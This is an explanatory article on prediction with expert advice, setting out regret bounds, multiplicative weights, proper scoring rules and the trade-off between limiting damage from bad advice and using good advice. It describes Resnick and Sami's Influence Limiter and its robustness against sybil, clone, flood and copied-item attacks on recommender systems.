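# Limiting damage from bad advice versus minimising total regret in online learning

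## Background: learning from advice one round at a time

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made one after another. A program makes a prediction, sees what happened, adjusts, and predicts again. The more familiar approach trains a model once on a fixed dataset and then uses it, and its guarantees hold only if future data resembles that dataset. Guarantees in online learning can hold without this condition, so it suits settings where the world keeps changing or where someone is trying to mislead the program.

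One of the oldest problems in online learning is prediction with expert advice. Before each prediction, the learner hears from several sources, but it doesn't know at first which, if any, to trust. They might be weather forecasters, rival computer models, or strangers who rate films on a website. Some may be ignorant, and some may want the learner to get it wrong. The literature calls them experts, but "adviser" is a safer word because the theory doesn't require them to know anything.

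### One round, then many

Suppose the task is to predict whether it will rain tomorrow. Each adviser announces a probability of rain, and the learner hears them all before committing to its own. Once the outcome is known, the learner and every adviser receive a loss, a number that scores how bad the forecast was. Under squared error, a forecast of probability p has a loss of (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 on a wet day and 0.64 on a dry one.

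The game then repeats for many rounds, and the theory assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. An adviser who did well last month may do terribly this month. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives spam filtering as an example of why this caution is needed. Spammers change their messages to get past the filter, so yesterday's spam is a poor sample of tomorrow's.

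With so little to go on, no learner can guarantee a small loss, because all the advisers may be hopeless. It can only guarantee to do about as well as the best of them. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate the idea with a client who has bought a prediction program and comes back to complain that some simple policy would have done much better. Total regret measures how much the client has to complain about. It is the learner's summed loss minus the summed loss of the best single adviser, chosen with hindsight:

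total regret = (learner's loss over all rounds) − (smallest loss of any one adviser over all rounds)

The benchmark is a single adviser for the whole period. A stricter benchmark would switch each round to whichever adviser is about to be right, but Blum and Mansour show that no learner can keep up with it. Suppose there are N advisers and T rounds, and in every round an adversary makes every adviser wrong except the one the learner trusts least. The learner then finishes at least T(1 − 1/N) behind the perfect switcher, which is close to the largest possible gap when there are many advisers.

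A learner has "no regret" when its average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, trace the term to this per-round average. The name is slightly misleading, because a no-regret learner's total regret can still grow without limit, provided it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

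### Multiplicative weights

The obvious strategy, following whichever adviser has the best record so far, can fail badly. An adversary who knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to the adviser the learner is about to follow and a loss of 0 to the others. The learner then loses in every one of the T rounds, while the best of the N advisers, as Blum and Mansour show, loses at most T/N. The same argument applies to every deterministic rule that follows one adviser at a time. Following the majority is no better, since most of the advisers may be wrong in every round, as Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) point out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*.

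Multiplicative weights spreads the trust around and moves it gradually. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner does three things:

1. It divides each adviser's weight by the total, which gives that adviser's share.
2. It forecasts the average of the advisers' forecasts, counting each in proportion to its share. (Alternatively it picks one adviser at random, with the shares as probabilities.)
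3. Once the outcome is in, it multiplies each adviser's weight by 1 − η × (that adviser's loss).

The number η, the learning rate, sets how harshly errors count, and the standard analysis allows values up to ½. A sister algorithm called Hedge multiplies by e^(−η × loss) instead, and its guarantees are very similar. Here are three days with two advisers, A and B, and η at ½:

| Day | A's forecast | B's forecast | Shares, A / B | Learner's forecast | Outcome | Losses, A / B / learner |
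|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50.0% / 50.0% | 0.60 | rain | 0.04 / 0.36 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 54.4% / 45.6% | 0.37 | dry | 0.36 / 0.01 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 49.6% / 50.4% | 0.55 | rain | 0.01 / 0.64 / 0.20 |

After the first day, A's weight drops to 1 − ½ × 0.04 = 0.98 and B's to 1 − ½ × 0.36 = 0.82, so A starts the second day with 54.4% of the total weight. The second day is dry and A forecasts it poorly. A's weight falls to 0.804 while B's falls only to 0.816, so B has slightly more weight on the third day, when it makes its worst forecast. After the third day, A's weight is 0.800 and B's is 0.555, which gives A 59% of the total. Over the three days A has lost 0.41, B 1.01 and the learner 0.50, so total regret is 0.09.

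### How much regret, and why not less

The proof that this works is short. In each round the total weight shrinks by exactly η times the share-weighted average of the advisers' losses, which is also what a learner picking at random would lose on average. On the first day that average is 0.20, and the total duly falls by a tenth, from 2 to 1.80. A learner with heavy losses must therefore have very little total weight left. But the total can never drop below the weight of the best adviser, which shrinks only with that adviser's own errors. For losses between 0 and 1, putting the two facts together gives

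learner's loss ≤ (1 + η) × (best adviser's loss) + (ln N) / η

A small η keeps the first term close to the best adviser's loss, but it inflates the second term, because the learner takes longer to find out who is good. Blum and Mansour balance the two by setting η to √(ln N / T), and the result is the standard bound:

total regret ≤ 2√(T ln N)

Here T is the number of rounds, N the number of advisers, and ln the natural logarithm. With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 96, or roughly 0.1 per round. With 100,000 rounds, it is about 960, or roughly 0.01 per round. Increasing the number of advisers from ten to a thousand multiplies the bound by only about 1.7.

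No algorithm can do much better in general, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose a fair coin decides each round which of two advisers loses 1 and which loses nothing, and the learner can only divide its trust between them. However it does so, it loses half a unit per round on average. After 10,000 rounds its expected loss is 5,000, but the luckier adviser will typically have lost about 40 units less, and this gap grows with the square root of T. Neither adviser has any skill, so the regret comes entirely from choosing the winner afterwards. Arora and colleagues extend the argument to N advisers and get a lower bound on regret of order √(T ln N), the same order as the upper bound that multiplicative weights achieves.

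Squared error is an exception to the general square-root rate. Suppose one adviser always forecasts 0, the other always forecasts 1, and a fair coin decides whether it rains. Each adviser loses half a unit per round on average, but a learner who blends them and says 0.5 loses only a quarter. This happens because squared error is curved, so the loss of an averaged forecast is never above the average of the losses. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) gives the standard result for losses with enough curvature, called exp-concave losses. If all advisers start with equal weight, Hedge has a total regret of at most (ln N)/η, which doesn't depend on T. Squared error on probabilities qualifies with η = ½, so the limit is 2 ln N, or about 4.6 for ten advisers, however long the game runs. The square-root rate applies to losses without curvature, such as a count of mistakes by a learner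 that has to say yes or no.

### What the learner gets to see

All of this requires the learner to be able to score every adviser after every round, a condition researchers call full information. Rain forecasting meets it, because anyone who knows whether it rained can score every forecast. Seldin's example is the stock market, where an investor learns the next day's price of every stock, including those she didn't buy.

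In medicine, by contrast, a doctor sees how a patient fares on the chosen treatment but never learns how the same patient would have fared on another. Feedback that reveals only the loss of the chosen option is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The learner has to try options that look inferior to find out about them, and each trial may add to its losses. A standard remedy, which Seldin sets out, is to run Hedge on estimated losses. The learner divides the loss it observed by the probability with which it chose that option, and enters zero for all the others. If it picks an option one time in ten, it multiplies that option's loss by ten whenever it picks it, which makes the estimates right on average. The estimates are also much noisier than observed losses, and the regret bound grows by a factor equal to the square root of the number of options, which is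 a little over three for ten options.

### Why honest forecasts pay

Squared error also gives self-interested advisers a reason to report what they believe. Suppose an adviser believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and that her pay falls as her loss rises. If she reports p, her expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest when p is exactly 0.7. Under absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, she would do better to exaggerate, because reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42 while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

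A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the idea to Glenn Brier, who arrived at squared error in 1950 while looking for a score that a dishonest weather forecaster could not game. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards instead of losses, which reverses the sign but doesn't change the property.

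Properness gives people a reason to be honest only if they care about their score. A publisher who wants a bad book recommended may accept a terrible score in exchange for the sales.

### Defaults, false identities and adversaries who react

A learner usually has a default, which is either what it would predict or do without advice or a fixed policy it already trusts. As examples, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, mention the standard-of-care protocol in medicine and an established index in finance. In the rain example, the default could be the long-run frequency of wet days. The default need not be good, but it is a fixed baseline for judging whether listening to advice has helped or hurt.

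The number of advisers, N, is hard to establish in practice because on most websites one person can open as many accounts as he likes. A sybil is one of several false identities that a single attacker runs. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions he considered extreme and unrealistic. Multiplicative weights gives every newcomer the same starting weight, so an attacker with 98 of 100 accounts begins with 98% of the total weight. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a commercial incentive for manipulating ratings. The article site Digg gave rise to a side market in which people could pay to have their articles rated highly, though an attacker who creates false raters doesn't need to pay them.

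Adversaries also differ in whether they can respond to the learner. A fixed (or oblivious) adversary chooses all its moves before the game starts. A reactive (or adaptive) adversary watches the learner and chooses each move in response. It might give honest advice until its weight is high, then lie when a lie does the most harm. The regret bound for multiplicative weights under full information still holds against a reactive adversary. Arora and colleagues stress that events may depend even on the learner's current weights. If the learner picks an adviser at random, the adversary may know the probabilities but not the draw. The analysis also lets the adversary control both the advice and the outcomes, whereas most real attackers have less control, such as someone who can post fake ratings for a bad film but can't make the viewer enjoy it.

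A learner among such advisers can lose by believing someone who is wrong or lying, or by disbelieving someone who is right. If it ignores everybody and sticks to the default, no liar can harm it, but it wastes all the good advice. Total regret weights the two kinds of loss equally, whereas Resnick and Sami put limiting the attacker's damage ahead of using honest advice. Choosing an objective for a learner that takes advice from strangers therefore means deciding how much good advice it may waste to cap the harm from bad advice.

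## The two errors inside total regret: using false information and ignoring good information

Resnick and Sami write that total regret "comes both from using false information and ignoring good information". Their letter has no formula for separating the two errors, but a simple case with one adviser and one default can illustrate them.

### Splitting regret for one adviser

In each round the learner puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the adviser and 1 − w on the default. Suppose its loss is the weighted average of their losses. This linear case also covers a learner who picks the adviser with probability w, and the default otherwise, and counts its expected loss. Let d be the adviser's loss minus the default's loss in that round, so d is positive when the adviser did worse.

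The learner's loss is then the default's loss plus w × d, while the adviser's loss is the default's loss plus d. Subtracting and summing over the rounds gives

regret to the default = sum of w × d

regret to the adviser = − sum of (1 − w) × d

Total regret compares the learner with whichever of the two did better over the whole run, so it is the larger of these two numbers. (The default counts here as one of the candidates for best adviser.)

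If the adviser is bad in every round, regret to the default is positive and comes entirely from using false information. Regret to the adviser is positive if the adviser is good in every round, because the learner ignores some good information. The learner still gains from listening, but less than it could have. In these clear-cut cases, total regret includes only one of the two errors, but the learner doesn't know beforehand which. A bound on total regret has to hold in both cases, and in that sense it combines the two objectives.

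Squared error makes the trade-off slightly less severe, because a blended forecast has a lower loss than the weighted average of the two separate losses. The reduction is w(1 − w) times the square of the gap between the forecasts, and both formulas above overstate regret by that amount. If the default forecast is 0.3, the adviser's is 0.9 and it rains, their average loss is 0.25, but a learner that forecasts 0.6 has a loss of only 0.16.

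### A hundred rounds

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the adviser is either bad throughout, with d = +0.2, or good throughout, with d = −0.2. The learner must choose one weight and keep it.

| Weight on the adviser | Damage if the adviser is bad | Ignored information if the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

A learner that wants the smallest worst-case regret chooses a weight of 0.5, since any other weight makes one of the two columns larger than 10. A learner that will accept at most 1 unit of damage can't go above 0.05, and 0.05 is its best choice because lower weights ignore more good advice. For each unit of damage it avoids, it ignores one more unit of good advice.

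A learner can reduce both errors by adjusting the weight it gives the adviser as it goes. Hedge, starting from equal weights and with its learning rate tuned to losses of this size, would finish about 1.7 units behind the better option instead of 10, whether the adviser was good or bad. But the two errors are still equal, and the damage from a bad adviser is still over the limit of 1.

The even split at 0.5 depends on the possible gain and harm being equal. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, does the same calculation for a planner dividing a population between an established treatment and a new one. If the new treatment could do at most g better or h worse than the old one, worst-case regret is smallest when a share g/(g + h) of the population receives it. In his school example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years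 of high school, and the district knows nothing about how a summer preparatory programme would change that. The average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4, so the possible gain is 1.3 years and the possible harm is 2.7. Minimising worst-case regret therefore means giving the programme to 1.3/4, or 32.5%, of the pupils.

When the stakes are unequal, the weights chosen under the two objectives also depend on different quantities. Suppose the adviser could raise the learner's loss by 0.3 a round or lower it by 0.1. A weight of 0.25 on the adviser then minimises worst-case regret, while limiting the damage to 1 over 100 rounds caps the weight at about 0.033. If the possible reduction rises to 0.9, the regret-minimising weight rises to 0.75, but the cap stays the same because it doesn't depend on how much good advice could help.

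Other positions lie in between. Andoni and Panigrahy (2013), in *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, consider an investor who has a risk-taking adviser and a conservative one, and who may be willing to accept more regret towards one than the other. They work out exactly which pairs of regrets a learner can achieve when older rounds count for less. For the fixed weights in the table, the two regrets in each achievable pair always add up to 20.

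### Net and round-by-round accounting

Now suppose the adviser helps by 0.2 in fifty of the rounds and harms by 0.2 in the other fifty. A learner with a fixed weight of 0.5 gains 5 units in the good rounds and loses 5 in the bad ones. The learner, the adviser and the default all finish with the same total, so total regret is zero. Yet the learner lost 5 units by using false information and missed another 5 by ignoring good information. A learner with a weight of 0.05 also has zero total regret, but it loses 0.5 units through the first error and 9.5 through the second.

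Total regret and regret to the default both let gains in one round cancel losses in another. The alternative is to add the harm in every bad round to the gain missed by ignoring good information in every good round, without cancelling. That sum is 10 for both learners, which is also how far each falls short of the previous section's perfect switcher, who knows in each round whether to listen.

Round-by-round accounting is more informative, but it allows only a weak guarantee because no learner can keep up with the perfect switcher. Here, an adversary who sees the weight can make any learner lose at least 10 units more than the perfect switcher over the 100 rounds. The standard bound on net regret is about 3.3 if each loss is between 0 and 0.2.

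The gains and losses cancelled exactly only because the weight stayed constant. Suppose the fifty good rounds come first, with the weight at 0.05, and the learner responds by raising it to 0.5 just as the bad rounds begin. The learner gains 0.5 units in the good rounds and loses 5 in the bad ones, so it finishes 4.5 units behind both the default and the adviser.

This can happen without malice. Even-Dar and colleagues describe two experts, one gaining 1 in every odd round and the other gaining 1 in every even round. Over T rounds each expert collects T/2, and so does a learner that never changes its weights. The standard algorithms shift some weight towards the expert that has just gained, which will gain nothing in the next round. Each shift is small, of order 1/√T, but the shifts recur throughout the game, and the learner ends up behind both experts by order √T.

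Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage. They contrast this with Wagman and Conitzer's proposal for voting systems, which limits how far each participant can change the outcome. A net limit lets helpful raters gain influence over time, so the system wastes less of what honest raters know. It also lets an attacker do more harm after he has been helpful. If a publisher's false account reduces a user's losses by 5 units by rating other books honestly, it can then increase them by up to 5 units plus the limit by praising the publisher's own books.

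Over the whole run, she is worse off by no more than the limit. That seems fair when the same person has both the good rounds and the bad ones, but it is harder to defend when each round involves a different patient, because one patient's recovery doesn't make up for another's bad treatment.

### Minimising the worst loss or the worst regret

A damage limit resembles two older rules in decision theory for people who can't assign probabilities to the possibilities they face, but it differs from both.

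One rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), is to pick the procedure whose largest possible risk is smallest, where risk means expected loss, including the cost of gathering data. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the proposal to a 1939 paper and describes how Wald later recast statistics as a game against Nature. Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature meant harm, though he didn't believe it did, and he never defended the rule much more strongly than that.

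The other rule is to minimise the worst regret. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage compares each choice with the best one available in the same circumstances and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. He called the shortfall "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional a word. He at first thought the idea was Wald's, until Wald told him otherwise. The mistake was natural because the two rules coincide when some choice always has a loss of zero, as in the problems Wald regarded as typical.

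They differ in the 100-round example once the default has losses of its own. If the default loses 30 units whatever the adviser is like, the learner loses 30 + 20w with a bad adviser and 30 − 20w with a good one, so the worst loss is smallest when the weight w is zero. Now suppose that the adviser is good only in difficult conditions, when the default would lose 60. The learner then loses 30 + 20w if the adviser is bad and 60 − 20w if he is good, so the worst loss is smallest at w = 0.75, where both losses are 45.

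| Objective | Weight if the default always loses 30 | Weight if the default loses 30 with a bad adviser and 60 with a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss | 0 | 0.75 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage of at most 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second case, the learner that minimises its worst-case loss risks 15 units of damage, far more than the limit allows. It relies on the adviser because doing so limits its losses when conditions are bad. The other two objectives give the same weights as before because they depend only on d, the difference between adviser and default.

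Savage thought that minimising the worst loss was "utterly untenable for statistics", and illustrated this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. A person who minimises the worst loss replaces the ladder even after many tests suggest that it is sound, unless a test is infallible. If the outcomes are measured as regret, using a defective ladder scores 9 and discarding a sound one scores 2, so even an imperfect test can change the decision. Someone deciding whether to follow an adviser can use the adviser's track record as a test in the same way.

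He also acknowledged his rule's weaknesses. A person who minimises the worst regret should toss a coin to decide whether to take an even-money bet that car engines would be obsolete by 1970, although anyone in 1954 could see that it was a bad bet. The 0.5 in the 100-round example has the same defect, because it would not change even if the adviser were almost certainly honest.

The best-known objection, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice among the others. Savage compares this to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. Suppose a riskier second adviser, B, joins the original one, A. If A is bad, B loses 60 more than the default over the 100 rounds. If A is good, B beats the default by 40 and A beats it by 20. Ignoring both advisers could now mean a regret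 of 40, and the only way to keep the worst regret down to 20 is to trust A completely. Adding B therefore raises the weight on A from 0.5 to 1, even though B itself gets no weight.

This is a practical worry on a website where anyone can open an account, because a stranger can supply B. A learner with a damage limit of 1 would not change its choice in this example. A offers a possible gain of 20 for a possible harm of 20, while B offers 40 for 60, so A still offers more possible gain for each unit of harm the limit allows.

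Savage replied to Chernoff that nobody claims the rule finds the best choice; it is a rule of thumb for situations where people can't say what "best" means. He found it acceptable when the worst regret was small compared with what other choices put at risk, and he thought that when it was, the usual reason was cheap observations. Online learning fits that description well, since the learner gets feedback after every round. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the second edition, he had lost faith even in this defence and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

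### Why a damage limit needs a second goal

A learner that aims only to minimise damage never follows the adviser. If it puts any weight on the adviser in the first round, the adviser may turn out to be bad from then on, and the learner finishes behind the default. To rule that out, it must start with a weight of zero. It then gains nothing in the first round that could offset a loss in the second, so the same reasoning keeps the weight at zero in every later round.

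A learner can guarantee that bad advice does no damage by ignoring all advice, but this guarantee is useless because the learner also gains nothing from good advice. Even-Dar and colleagues make the same point about regret to the average of the experts, which a learner can keep at zero by never changing its equal weights. In Resnick and Sami's setting, the equivalent is a recommender that ignores every rating.

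A positive limit, however small, breaks the deadlock because it lets the learner risk some loss, and any gains can allow it to risk more later. But many strategies respect the same limit, including one that ignores every adviser, so the learner needs another criterion to choose among them. Resnick and Sami's criterion is to waste as little honest information as possible.

Classical hypothesis testing has the same structure. The statistician caps the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, then looks for the test most likely to reject a false one. Wald thought such a cap could be desirable when the errors differ completely in kind, for instance when one causes deaths and the other only loses money.

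Manski objects that this practice puts the burden of proof on new treatments. He sees no intrinsic reason to count the harm from adopting a bad treatment more heavily than the harm from rejecting a good one. He also objects that error probabilities don't measure how much damage an error does. A damage limit avoids the second objection because it measures harm in units of loss, but the first applies to it in full.

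Resnick and Sami would answer that limiting the damage removes the attacker's reason to attack, so the limit affects how much bad advice the learner receives. Manski's planner faces no attacker, since a summer programme doesn't get worse when a school district decides to trust it.

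## Damage limits as the first goal: the Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n false identities cannot cause more than c units of immediate damage, summed over all items. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) gives an algorithm that meets this definition for any n and c the designer picks, under mild technical assumptions about the attack.

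The number n includes every account the attacker ever uses, even abandoned ones. The number c is in units of loss. Squared error on a probability runs from 0 to 1, so c = 1 is the harm of turning one perfect forecast into a completely wrong one. The damage is net, so an account's helpful ratings offset its harmful ones. It is also immediate, meaning that it counts only the change each rating makes to the forecast when the rating arrives.

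The limit applies separately to each target, meaning a person who receives recommendations or a group of people who all receive the same ones. A rater can therefore have a high reputation with one target and none with another. An attacker can also use the same n accounts to do up to c units of damage to each of 10,000 targets.

Many other defences try to detect fake profiles by their rating patterns, and attackers respond by changing the patterns. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) still describes this as a cat-and-mouse game. An (n, c)-robust recommender doesn't need to know which accounts are fake, and its limit on damage holds however few of the other raters are honest.

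### Reputation as a betting budget

The design comes from prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the current price serves as a forecast of its probability. Under one set of rules, the market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price is later paid in proportion to how much the move reduced the forecast's loss. If the move increased the loss, the trader has to pay instead, so a trader with a small budget can afford only small moves.

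The Influence Limiter simulates such a market on top of an ordinary recommender. The forecast is the probability that the target will like an item. Ratings arrive one at a time, and each is a trade, with the rater's reputation as her budget.

1. Each new rater starts with a reputation of e^(−λ). The designer sets λ to ln(n/c), which makes the starting reputation c/n.
2. When a rater with reputation R rates an item, her influence β is the smaller of 1 and R.
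3. Let q be the current forecast, and p the forecast the recommender would make if it counted her rating in full. The new forecast is (1 − β) × q + β × p.
4. Once the target has rated the item, the rater's reputation changes by β × (loss of q − loss of p).

Under the fourth line, raters earn reputation only by improving on the existing forecast, so they earn nothing by agreeing with one that is already right.

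Suppose n is 1,000 and c is 1, so a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.001. The forecast for a book is 0.5, and her rating would move it to 0.9 if it counted in full. Because her influence is 0.001, the forecast moves a thousandth of that distance, to 0.5004.

| | Target likes the book | Target dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the old forecast, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss of the rater's forecast, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
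| Rater's reputation afterwards | 0.00124 | 0.00044 |
| Loss of the new forecast, 0.5004 | 0.2496 | 0.2504 |

Her reputation rises by 24% if she was right and falls by 56% if she was wrong, so it takes about four good ratings to make up for a bad one. If she keeps being right about items whose forecast is 0.5, her reputation passes 1 after 33 ratings, and from then on her ratings count in full. Until then, limiting the damage she could do means wasting much of what she knows.

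### Why the limit holds

The proof has three steps. It works for squared error and any other convex loss between 0 and 1. Convexity means that a blended forecast's loss is never more than the weighted average of the individual forecasts' losses.

The first step shows that reputation never goes negative. The difference between two losses is never below −1, so a rater's reputation can fall by at most β in one update, and β is never larger than the rater's current reputation.

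The second step compares the change in reputation with what the rating really did to the forecast. By convexity,

loss of new forecast ≤ (1 − β) × (loss of q) + β × (loss of p)

Subtracting both sides from the loss of q gives

real improvement ≥ β × (loss of q − loss of p) = change in reputation

So a rater never gains more reputation than the good she does, and she always loses at least as much as the harm she does. In the example, a correct rating improves the forecast by 0.00040 and raises her reputation by 0.00024. A wrong one worsens the forecast by 0.00040 and lowers her reputation by 0.00056.

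The third step adds up all of an account's ratings. The account's total improvement to the forecasts is at least its final reputation minus its starting reputation, e^(−λ). The final reputation can't be below zero, so the total can't be below −e^(−λ). An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most n × e^(−λ) = n × c/n = c units of net damage.

The argument holds regardless of what the attacker knows or when his accounts rate items, but it requires the target to rate each item herself, because an item she never rates doesn't reach the fourth line. Lowering the forecast for a good book is therefore safer for an attacker than promoting a bad one, because if the forecast falls low enough, she won't read the book and nobody will find out that the rating was false.

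Kutty and Sami, in *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice*, modify the algorithm to deal with this. They assume that the target inspects only items whose forecast reaches some threshold, and they raise a small random fraction ε of the items to that threshold so that she also inspects some items with low forecasts. The system catches some lies only a fraction ε of the time, so the penalty has to be 1/ε times as large to be right on average. To keep reputations from going negative, they cut an account's influence to ε times its reputation. With ε at 0.05, a rater needs a reputation of 20 instead of 1 before her ratings count in full. The damage limit also becomes a limit on expected damage, because the actual damage depends on which items the algorithm happens to raise.

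### Clones, floods and accounts that help each other

A clone copies an honest user's ratings to gain a reputation it can later abuse. If the honest user has full influence and has already moved the forecast to 0.9, a clone that repeats her rating doesn't change the forecast, so it gains no reputation. Kutty and Sami count this as an advantage over standard algorithms for advisers who skip some rounds. Those algorithms treat all the advice in a round as simultaneous, so they can't distinguish a copy from the original.

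The protection is weaker while the original rater is new. Her rating moves the forecast only to 0.5004, so a clone who repeats it a minute later earns almost as much as she does. The clone thus gains influence without contributing any knowledge of its own. The damage limit still holds, because the clone has moved the forecast further in the right direction and can later do no more harm than the good it has done plus c/n.

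An attacker can also create many random profiles and wait for some to be lucky. Suppose 1,000 profiles, with a combined reputation of 1, guess 0.9 or 0.1 at random on items whose forecast is close to 0.5. Each guess multiplies a profile's reputation by 1.24 or 0.44 with equal probability, or by 0.84 on average. After ten items, about one of the 1,000 profiles will have been right every time, with a reputation of only 0.0086. The profiles' combined reputation will have fallen to about 0.17 on average.

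The flood does more harm if the accounts act together from the start. If all 1,000 newcomers say 0.9 about the same bad book, they raise its forecast from 0.5 to about 0.75 and do 0.32 units of damage. They lose 0.39 of their combined reputation, so when they do the same with a second bad book, the damage is about 0.22. The total damage stays below 1 however many books they try.

Accounts under common control might also try to pass reputation to each other. Suppose sybils A and B each have a reputation of 0.5, and their owner knows that the target will like a certain film. A reports 0.1, which lowers the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3, and B then reports 0.9, which raises it to 0.6. B's reputation rises to 0.74, instead of the 0.62 it would have reached if A had reported nothing. But A's falls to 0.22, so A loses 0.28 to add 0.12 to B's gain. The second step of the proof rules out any profitable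 version of this trick, because the pair's combined reputation can't rise by more than they improve the forecast.

It is harder to deal with whitewashing, in which a user with a bad reputation comes back under a new name. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) lists it among the main threats to reputation systems. In the Influence Limiter, each new name allows another c/n of damage. A website that sets n at 1,000 limits the damage to c if an attacker opens 1,000 accounts and then stops. If he can open 1,000 more every month, the limit grows by c every month. The designer can choose a larger n, but this means trusting honest newcomers even less, and no finite n limits the total damage from an attacker who never stops opening accounts.

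### Why honest ratings earn the most reputation

A defence would do harm if it made honest people distort their ratings to gain influence. The Influence Limiter avoids this by using a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. When a rater arrives, she can't control the current forecast or her own influence, so she maximises her expected reputation by reporting the forecast she believes.

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the target will like a book, and the current forecast is 0.5. If she proposes 0.9, her reputation will grow by 16% on average. It would grow by 15% if she exaggerated to 1, and by 12% if she proposed a more cautious 0.7.

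Resnick and Sami conclude that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly. This doesn't quite hold when her reputation is near 1, because influence stops rising at 1 even if reputation keeps growing. If the same rater has a reputation of 0.95, an honest rating gives her an expected influence of 0.94 on the next item. A timid rating of 0.6 gives her 0.98, because she reaches full influence if she is right and loses little if she is wrong. But she gives up some reputation that would have protected her influence against later mistakes, so a rater who looks further ahead has less reason to be timid.

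Kutty and Sami point out that rewarding raters for improving the forecast gives a disproportionate share of the credit to whoever contributes a piece of information first, so raters may race each other when the information is public. For example, someone who copies a book's score from a newspaper could get more credit than a critic who reads the book before rating it.

### The patient attacker

Suppose an attacker with one account gives helpful ratings on 1,000 items. For each one, the forecast is 0.5 before he rates, he predicts 0.9, and the target likes the item. After 33 items his ratings count in full, and each of the remaining 967 adds 0.24 to his reputation. He finishes with a reputation of about 233 and has reduced the target's losses by about the same amount.

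He then starts to mislead her by rating items she will dislike at 0.9. Each of these ratings does 0.56 units of damage and lowers his reputation by the same amount. He can do this 415 times before his influence drops below 1. By the time his influence is nearly gone, he has done about 233 units of damage, and the target is about as well off over the whole run as she would have been without him.

So the theorem holds, but the recommender follows a known liar at full strength for more than 400 items in a row. In a group, the later victims may not be the people who gained earlier. Because the algorithm counts every item equally, even a single user may object if the early items were cheap paperbacks and the later ones were laptops. A designer could weight each loss by what is at stake, so that a laptop would use up more of the attacker's reputation than a paperback. The proof would still work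 as long as the weighted losses stayed between 0 and 1.

Capping reputation at 1 would be a blunter remedy. The damage limit would still hold, since the cap only removes earned reputation, and no account could do more than 1 unit of damage after any point in its history. In the example, the attacker's late damage would fall from 233 units to less than 1. But an honest expert who had given 1,000 good ratings would lose more than half her influence after one bad mistake, just as a newcomer does.

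Without a cap, the attacker must still do 233 units of good first, but that may not deter him much. Oostendorp and Sami show in *The Copied Item Injection Attack* that being helpful can take very little effort. The attacker finds an old item that people liked, posts a copy as new, and has his false accounts rate it highly before anyone else does. He can predict that people will like the copy because they liked the original. The recommender doesn't detect the copy, so it credits his accounts with a discovery.

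Their evidence comes from Slashdot, a technology news site where readers score comments from −1 to 5 and users whose comments score highly get a better starting score for later ones. They searched 20.8 million comments for copies of comments that had scored 4 or 5. After strict filtering to remove quotations and habitual reposts, 735 probable plagiarisms remained. On average, these scored 2.15, compared with 1.16 for all comments, and scored 0.73 points higher than the same users' other comments. Slashdot had tried to stop the practice in March 2001 by rejecting exact duplicates. Of the 707 copies posted after that date, 618 differed from the original only in punctuation or spacing.

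The study shows that people copy items to earn credit and that it works, but it doesn't show that anyone has beaten the Influence Limiter this way, because Slashdot doesn't run it. Even if someone did, the damage theorem would hold, because the early ratings on a copied item really do improve its forecast. But copying would give an attacker an easy way to make helpful ratings that offset harmful ones. Oostendorp and Sami suggest scoring early raters against the average for similar existing items. If the forecast for a copy starts where the original's finished, raters can't earn anything by predicting that people will like it.

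### Damage that arrives later

The most serious gap in the guarantee is that it covers only immediate damage. A false rating stays in the recommender's data and can make the recommender use later, honest ratings less well.

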